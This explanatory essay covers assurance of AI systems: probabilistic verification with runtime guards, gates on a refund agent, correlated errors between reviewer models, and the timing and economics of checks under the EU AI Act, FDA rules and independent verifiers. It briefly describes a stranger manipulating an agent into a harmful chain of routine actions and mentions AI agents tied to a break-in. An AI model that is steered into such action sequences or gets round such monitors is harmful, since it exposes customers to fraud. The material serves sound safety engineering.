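The system had two safety requirements: the plane must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must never be more than 35 degrees off. The researchers couldn't model every picture the camera might take, so they replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They built the table from 11,108 pictures with known positions by counting how often each true position led to each estimate. For one of three heading categories, the network was right in 4,748 of 7,035 pictures, so they set its chance of being right at 67.5 per cent whenever the plane was in that category. PRISM, a program that analyses random processes, combined the table with simple models of the plane and the controller to calculate the probability that the plane would ever break each requirement.

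The researchers also added a runtime guard that used patterns of activity inside the network to reject pictures the network was likely to misread. Of the 11,108 pictures, 9,125 (82.1 per cent) passed. When a picture fails, the system takes another, and after a set number of consecutive failures it stops or switches to a safe mode. The researchers rebuilt the table from the pictures that passed and ran the analysis again. The guard judges one picture at a time, but it affects the probability calculated for the whole journey. Pasareanu reports that the guard helped in the experiments and that more accurate estimates made the system safer.

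The table comes from a sample, so the researchers used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the final probabilities. These intervals account for the limited number of pictures, but they depend on the assumptions that the pictures are representative and that conditions won't change.

The model also assumes that successive errors are independent, given the plane's position. Suppose three bad estimates in a row would take a plane off the taxiway, and each estimate is bad with probability 0.1. If the errors are independent, the chance that the next three are all bad is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. But a skid mark or low sun could spoil several pictures in a row. If each bad estimate has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another, the probability rises to 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 6.4 per cent.

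A separate worst-case analysis in Pasareanu's slides uses no probabilities. It allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, then calculates the weakest assumption about them that guarantees the plane's safety. Some errors are harmless. For example, when the plane is well to one side and pointing well away from the line, the assumption permits the network to report it as near the centre or as pointing nearly straight, but not both. A monitor can check the network's outputs against the assumption and stop the plane if they violate it. This gives a stronger guarantee within the model, but the monitor would often stop the plane if the network were inaccurate.

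### How combination fails

**Harmless steps can add up to a forbidden result.** Zheng and colleagues warn that decisions that each look plausible can together break a safety requirement. Suppose the refund agent may change a customer's email address, send a password reset and issue store credit, all of which are routine. If a stranger persuades the agent to do all three on someone else's account, the stranger can spend the credit. A gate could prevent this by tracking email changes and blocking credit for a week after each one. But someone has to think of the dangerous sequence first, and the number of possible sequences grows quickly with each new tool.

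**Safe components can interact badly.** In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) distinguish component failures from system failures, in which parts that each work as specified interact in a way nobody anticipated. They suggest that many of the worst recent accidents were system failures, or began with a faulty part and spread through unanticipated interactions. Their examples include Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447.

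Two of the shop's modules could each meet their specifications and still fail together. One holds any refund above the order price until a person has reviewed it. The other approves any request still open after 48 hours, because the shop promises an answer within that time. Over a long weekend with no staff, the shop pays every suspicious refund that the first module held. An assume-guarantee proof would have exposed the problem if someone had written down the assumption that held refunds stay held until someone reviews them.

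Tan notes that if reviewers look only at what the automatic checks leave over, any requirement missing from both the automatic checks' list and the reviewers' list goes unchecked. A correct checker can also receive wrong data from an earlier stage, so Tan does not claim that guarantees for the separate units make the whole workflow correct.

**Checkers can share their errors.** Suppose two models review each refund, and each misses 1 per cent of improper ones. If their misses are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. If each model also misses half of the improper refunds the other misses, both will miss one in 200, or 50 times as many. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models in which Kim and colleagues found substantially correlated errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The shop should measure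 how often both reviewers miss the same planted errors. It may gain more from pairing a model with a different kind of check, such as comparing refunds with the courier's records, than from adding a second model.

**Some requirements cannot be reduced to checks on single cases.** Suppose an agent's approval rates for English and Spanish requests may differ by at most five points. It has approved 80 of 100 requests in English and 75 of 100 in Spanish, so the gap is already at the limit. The next request is in Spanish, from someone who wants a refund for an item she never bought. Refusing it would lower the Spanish approval rate to 75 out of 101 and widen the gap to 5.7 points, but approving it would break the refund policy, so the gate cannot satisfy both requirements.

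A gate can maintain an invariant only if every state that satisfies the invariant leaves at least one acceptable next step. The warehouse robot always has such a step because it can always brake. A gate that enforces the limit on the approval gap can reach a state with no acceptable next step, so the shop has to rely on its fairness monitor and quarterly audit instead.

### Assuring the system around the AI

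AI components are hard to understand, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that engineers should rely on them as little as possible. Critical systems typically need a failure rate below one in a billion, which testing alone can't establish. Engineers of conventional systems therefore also rely on a thorough understanding of how each part works, which Bloomfield and Rushby think is currently infeasible for machine learning. They recommend surrounding the AI with several layers of simpler guards and backups, so that weak assumptions about the AI can still support strong claims about the system. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they go further and urge engineers to stop trying to align AI models and concentrate on using AI safely.

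The derivation at the start of this section is the best case for Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, because it assumes nothing about the AI. But they acknowledge that a guard for a self-driving car may itself need AI to see the road. The argument then has to combine a proof about the guard's logic with a measured error rate for its vision, and researchers have no general method for combining such different guarantees. Tan's framework deliberately gives no combined guarantee for a workflow, because the workflow's units offer different kinds of assurance.

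Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis, calls the combination of such results its central open problem. Guo tried to combine a guarantee about fine-tuning a model with one about retrieving documents for it and found three obstacles:

- The fine-tuning guarantee concerns average performance and holds for most training samples, while the retrieval guarantee applies to each question.
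- Fine-tuning can change which documents the system retrieves.
- Both kinds of error may have the same cause in the training data.

Guo notes that the union bound still applies but gives a weaker result than a proper combination would.

Guo derives a formula for combining errors in reasoning with errors in retrieval, assuming that reasoning errors at successive steps are independent. For an assistant that interprets regulations, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 31.1 per cent, but the assistant answered 87.4 per cent of 300 questions correctly. Guo attributes the difference to layers of the system that the formula leaves out. If so, the formula doesn't give an upper limit on the complete system's accuracy.

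Guarantees are simple to combine when they concern the same cases. Suppose an engineer has proved that the gate never refunds more than the recorded price and never pays without a recorded return. Staff check 3,000 random price records and 3,000 random return records and find no errors. They can then be 95 per cent confident that each error rate is at most 0.1 per cent. By the union bound, at most 0.2 per cent of refunds are wrong because of an error in the price or return record. Each estimate has a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so by the same bound the combined claim has at least 90 per cent confidence. The result is a modest but usable guarantee, as long as future records resemble the samples.

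The same method wouldn't work for Tan's wing spar, because it was a single project and there were no similar cases from which to estimate an error rate. Where a person approved part of the work, the record shows who approved it and on what evidence, but not how likely the decision was to be right.

Bloomfield and Rushby's approach is therefore strongest when a simple program can recognise a breach, as it can with the refund limits. For general-purpose assistants, they concede that correctness is hard to specify or check and that the guard will probably need more AI. If the shop wants to stop its agent from misleading customers about their rights, the guard would have to be another language model, whose reliability would depend on its training and testing. This dependence weakens the case for giving up on better models. Bloomfield and Rushby were more moderate in their 2024 report, where they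 accepted that assurance would need work on the AI as well as on the system around it.

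## Choosing when to check

Since the time of a check doesn't determine what it covers, a company has to choose the time based on what it will know at that point, what the check will cost, how quickly a mistake does harm and whether anyone can undo that harm.

### When a runtime review pays for itself

Consider a much larger shop, whose agent decides 100,000 refunds a month and gets 100 of them wrong. A second model could review each decision before any money moves. At 5 cents a review, this would cost 5,000 dollars a month. The alternative is to deal with the errors afterwards:

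- If staff can find and reverse each error for 30 dollars, waiting costs 3,000 dollars and is cheaper than the review.
- If each error is an irreversible loss of 200 dollars, waiting costs 20,000 dollars, or four times as much as the review.

These figures assume that the review catches every error and never blocks a correct decision. If it catches only some errors but still has no false alarms, it pays for itself when:

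r < e × d × h

Here r is the cost of one review, e is the share of decisions that are wrong, d is the share of errors that the review catches, and h is the cost of an error that gets through. With a perfect review, the break-even value of h is 0.05 / 0.001, or 50 dollars. If the review catches 80 of the 100 errors, the break-even value rises to 62.50 dollars. At 200 dollars an error, the shop would pay 5,000 dollars for the review and lose 4,000 dollars to the 20 errors that the review missed. If the review also blocked 1 per cent of correct decisions, and each cost 5 dollars to sort out, that would add about 5,000 dollars. The total would be about 14,000 dollars, still less than the 20,000 dollars that the errors would cost without a review.

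The 3,000-dollar cost of waiting also depends on staff finding every error. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses often complain, but those it overpays usually don't. If 40 of the 100 errors go unnoticed and cost 200 dollars each, waiting costs 60 × 30 + 40 × 200 = 9,800 dollars, and the review is cheaper.

The shop can review only some of the decisions. Suppose 80 of the errors occur among the 10,000 requests that come with a photo. Reviewing only those requests costs 500 dollars, and the 20 remaining errors cost 200 dollars each. The total is 4,500 dollars, slightly less than the cost of reviewing every decision.

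An earlier fix can make a later check unnecessary. If an engineer fixes a fault before launch that would have caused 80 errors a month, the remaining 20 errors a month cost at most 4,000 dollars, so a full review for 5,000 dollars is no longer worthwhile. If the fix costs 6,000 dollars and the errors are irreversible, the fix pays for itself in under two weeks. If staff can reverse each error for 30 dollars, the fix takes two and a half months to pay for itself, and by then the shop may have switched to a new model and need to repeat the work.

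Averages don't show how quickly a new fault can do damage. If a faulty update causes 100 errors a day, about 9,000 could get through before a quarterly audit found the problem, compared with about 100 before a daily check. The shop could also hold each payment for a day, which would give staff time to cancel errors but make honest customers wait longer.

### Waiting until the details are known

Some requirements are hard to verify before deployment because the engineers don't yet know where and how people will use the system. Ring and Lüth, in *Let's Prove it Later*, study this problem with an access-control system for a building such as a nuclear power plant. Each person carries a card that opens certain rooms. In an emergency, the system unlocks some doors for everyone, and it must satisfy two requirements:

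- Everyone can reach a safe room.
- Nobody can enter a room that their card doesn't allow.

In their example, Anna and Ben (the names are added here) are in a room they can leave only through room a or room b. Anna's card allows only a, and Ben's allows only b. Unlocking the route through a would let Ben into a room he is forbidden to enter, and unlocking the route through b would do the same for Anna. If both routes stay locked, Anna and Ben are trapped.

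The requirements therefore can't hold for every possible building and every set of permissions. To prove them at design time, engineers would first have to describe which buildings and permissions are safe. Ring and Lüth consider three later moments for the proof. An invented building with ten rooms and five cards gives a sense of how much each proof has to cover:

| When the system verifies | What it knows | What the proof must cover |
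|---|---|---|
| **After installation** | The building | About 10¹⁵ combinations of permissions, each with many arrangements of people |
| **When permissions change** | The building and the permissions | At most 100,000 arrangements of people |
| **When someone asks to enter a room** | All of this, and where everyone is | One arrangement |

A solver doesn't have to try these one at a time, but fixing more of the details usually makes a proof much easier. Waiting also made the specification simpler, since nobody had to define a safe building in advance. The solver's proof that a safe set of doors exists also identifies the doors, so Ring and Lüth didn't write a program to find escape routes.

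Waiting to check can inconvenience the people in the building. If the system checks only when someone asks to enter a room, it must keep Ben out of the shared room until Anna has left. He might walk a long way round and then get stuck at the last door. In the demonstration, simulated people gathered outside rooms they couldn't enter. A check can also come too late to be useful, for example if the system looks for an escape route only after the emergency has begun.

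Ring and Lüth prefer to verify whenever permissions change, when an administrator is present to deal with a failure. Although this check happens after deployment, its result covers every arrangement of people until permissions change again. They advise against verifying at critical moments or where a failed check would leave someone stuck, for instance inside a security gate. They say engineers should still prove whatever they can at design time.

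The shop could use the same approach for its refund agent. Whenever someone changes a setting, the shop could check for conflicts like the one between its hold on suspicious refunds and its automatic approval after 48 hours. An engineer would then be there to fix them.

### How earlier proofs reduce later checks

In *Pipeline Denotational Design*, Karayannidis (2026) moves checks on data pipelines in the opposite direction, from runtime to design time. Data pipelines are programs that collect, combine and summarise records, for example to produce a shop's monthly sales report.

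One common fault is mistaking what each row of a table stands for. Suppose a customer has three order lines in one table and four shipments in another. A program that joins the tables on the customer's number gets 3 × 4 = 12 rows, and adding them up counts the revenue four times and the shipped units three times. The program runs without an error, and it gives the right totals for a test customer with one order line and one shipment.

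Karayannidis's method works out what a row stands for after each step, using only the declared structure of the tables. It can detect this fault before the program reads any data. How much remains to check at runtime depends on how much the engineers establish beforehand:

- With tests alone, they need at least one query on real data at each step.
- With the checker now in use, they settle the structural questions before launch, but still need queries about values, such as whether every order belongs to a known customer.
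- With a machine-checked proof of the whole design, they need to check only the data that enters the pipeline.

When a pipeline f is deterministic, any requirement on its output is also a requirement on its input. If the output must satisfy P, the input x must make P(f(x)) true. If engineers prove that good inputs lead to good results at every step, the runtime check has to establish only that the inputs are good. In a large pipeline, this could replace hundreds of queries.

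Fewer checks don't always mean less computing. If the pipeline adds up each customer's refunds and no total may exceed 1,000 dollars, a check on the incoming data would have to do the same additions. The proof also doesn't show that the running software matches the design, which requires separate evidence.

Karayannidis describes the design-time checks as having "zero cost", but this means only that they don't read data. People still have to write the specification and, for the strictest version, the proofs. The paper has no measured results yet, only a plan for an evaluation on five pipelines. It describes two real faults that experienced engineers introduced and that Claude Opus 4.8 reproduced when it worked without the method. These examples show that the faults can occur, but not how many the method would prevent in ordinary projects.

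### The EU AI Act

Laws can also require checks at several times. The EU AI Act does this for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. A refund agent probably isn't one of them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the Act with this year's amendments. Its main checking duties are:

| Duty | When it applies | What it covers |
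|---|---|---|
| **Conformity assessment** (Article 43) | Before the system goes on the market or into use, and again after a substantial modification | Whether the system as a whole meets the Act's requirements |
| **Logging** (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | During use; companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months | Events in individual runs, which can also support wider audits |
| **Human oversight** (Article 14) | During use | Mostly single outputs, which a person must be able to override; the person must also be able to stop the system |
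| **Post-market monitoring** (Article 72) | Throughout the system's lifetime | Performance across many cases |
| **Incident reporting** (Article 73) | Normally within 15 days of learning of a serious incident | One incident and its cause |

The reporting deadlines get shorter as the harm gets worse. Providers have at most ten days after a death and two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

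Providers carry out their own conformity assessments for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so an outsider doesn't necessarily check the system before release. The minimum period for keeping logs also limits later checks. If a company deletes its logs after six months, an applicant who complains in November about a rejection in April has no record to rely on.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's core requirements for high-risk systems, including logging and human oversight. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation explains that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed, whether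 or not the standards are finished.

The articles on conformity assessment, monitoring and incident reporting are outside the postponed sections. They have applied since 2 August 2026, under the general rule that Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces. But they concern high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so these duties seem to have little practical effect until the later dates.

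Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030. The rule could encourage companies to launch early and then avoid redesigning their systems. It also exempts older systems from post-market monitoring, although a company could monitor an existing system without redesigning it.

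### Approving the checks for future changes

An assessment before release becomes less informative each time the system changes, but a full reassessment after every update could delay useful improvements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this through predetermined change control plans, which Congress added to medical device law in December 2022. Normally, a manufacturer must apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If the FDA has approved a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without a new application.

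The FDA's guidance for AI-enabled devices recommends that a plan have three parts:

- A description of the intended changes.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks.

For example, a company might sell software that finds fractures in X-rays. Its plan could let it retrain the software on images from new scanners and release the new version, but only if that version finds at least 92 per cent of the fractures in a separate set of images. The company would also have to submit a new application before it used the software to look for tumours, because that would change what the device is for.

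The FDA approves the specification and the test in advance, and the manufacturer runs the test later, when the new version exists. The FDA doesn't have to approve each result before release, so the protocol has to prevent the manufacturer from testing inadequate versions until one passes. If each inadequate version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, a manufacturer that tests 20 of them has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one pass. A good protocol would limit the number of attempts or require new test images.

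The EU AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider specified a change in advance and the original conformity assessment covered it, the change doesn't count as a substantial modification and doesn't require a new assessment.

### Independent verification organizations

Several US states are creating a role for independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends using IVOs to assess a model before release, a product built with it, a deployment in a particular setting and the system in use. A finding should apply only to the version and use that the IVO examined. If a developer updates a language model, or an employer starts using an email assistant to rank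 job applicants, the old finding shouldn't apply to the new version or use.

The reviewed laws often set fixed intervals for checks instead. Illinois will require annual audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a bill in Congress would require assessments every six months. California's law lets bodies qualify as independent verification organisations but doesn't require any developer to hire one.

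Checks at fixed intervals are easy to enforce, but a developer could change its model the day after an annual audit, leaving the finding out of date for almost a year. Tying checks to changes, as Ring and Lüth do with permissions, avoids that gap. This approach would still miss problems that arise when only the users change, so Kalkar and colleagues also want continued monitoring of incidents and real use.

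They don't think every system needs an IVO. Their criteria for deciding which ones do include how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether existing oversight is good enough. They cite a survey in which respondents considered IVOs useful mainly for high-risk uses and rated a combination of IVOs and other mechanisms at least as highly as IVOs alone. The survey is evidence of what people expect, and most of these schemes are too new to show whether they reduce harm. All four authors are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they work in a field that would grow under their proposals.

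### Prevention or later liability

A government could require checks, or it could make companies pay for the harm they cause and let them decide which checks are worthwhile. Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two approaches. If a company expects to pay for all the harm, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

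Shavell identified two conditions that favour liability. The first is that companies know more than regulators about their own risks and the cost of reducing them. A rule that forced every large shop to review all its refunds would make sense where errors cost 200 dollars each, but a shop that could reverse its errors for 30 dollars each would spend 5,000 dollars a month to save 3,000. The second is that courts are cheaper to use than regulators, because courts act only after someone has suffered harm and sues, while a regulator has to supervise careful companies as well as careless ones.

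Regulation has the advantage when companies can escape lawsuits. Suppose the shop's 100 errors a month each cost a customer 200 dollars, but only one victim in five makes a successful claim. The shop expects to pay 4,000 dollars a month in compensation, so it has no financial reason to spend 5,000 on a review that would prevent 20,000 dollars of harm. Few people would go to court over 200 dollars, and some may never learn the agent made a mistake. Victims may also be unable to prove who was responsible. Without OpenAI's records, for example, Hugging Face might have struggled to link the July break-in to OpenAI's agents.

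Regulation also works better than liability when a company couldn't pay for the harm it caused. Suppose a start-up with assets of 1 million dollars has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing 1 billion dollars of damage. The expected harm is 1 million dollars a year, but the start-up can lose no more than its assets, so its expected liability is only 1,000 dollars a year. It would have little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap if an insurer were willing to cover the full amount and could tell careful companies from careless ones.

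For AI, this makes the case for early checks strongest for catastrophes and for small losses spread over many people. The damage from a catastrophe could exceed any developer's assets, and small, widespread losses may never lead to a lawsuit. Kalkar and colleagues complain that current US laws and proposals concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models and neglect everyday harm, and Shavell's argument about lawsuits supports their criticism. Liability works better when an identifiable victim suffers a substantial loss, the cause can be traced from records, and the company can afford to pay.

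Shavell concluded that neither approach is generally sufficient and that governments should often combine them. He also argued that following the regulations shouldn't automatically protect a company from liability, because a general rule can't require every precaution that makes sense in a particular case. Connecticut's pilot scheme for IVOs will test how the two approaches fit together. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass verification can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which appears to be weaker than immunity. If a certificate were a complete defence, a company would have less reason to fix a fault that the verifier hadn't looked for.
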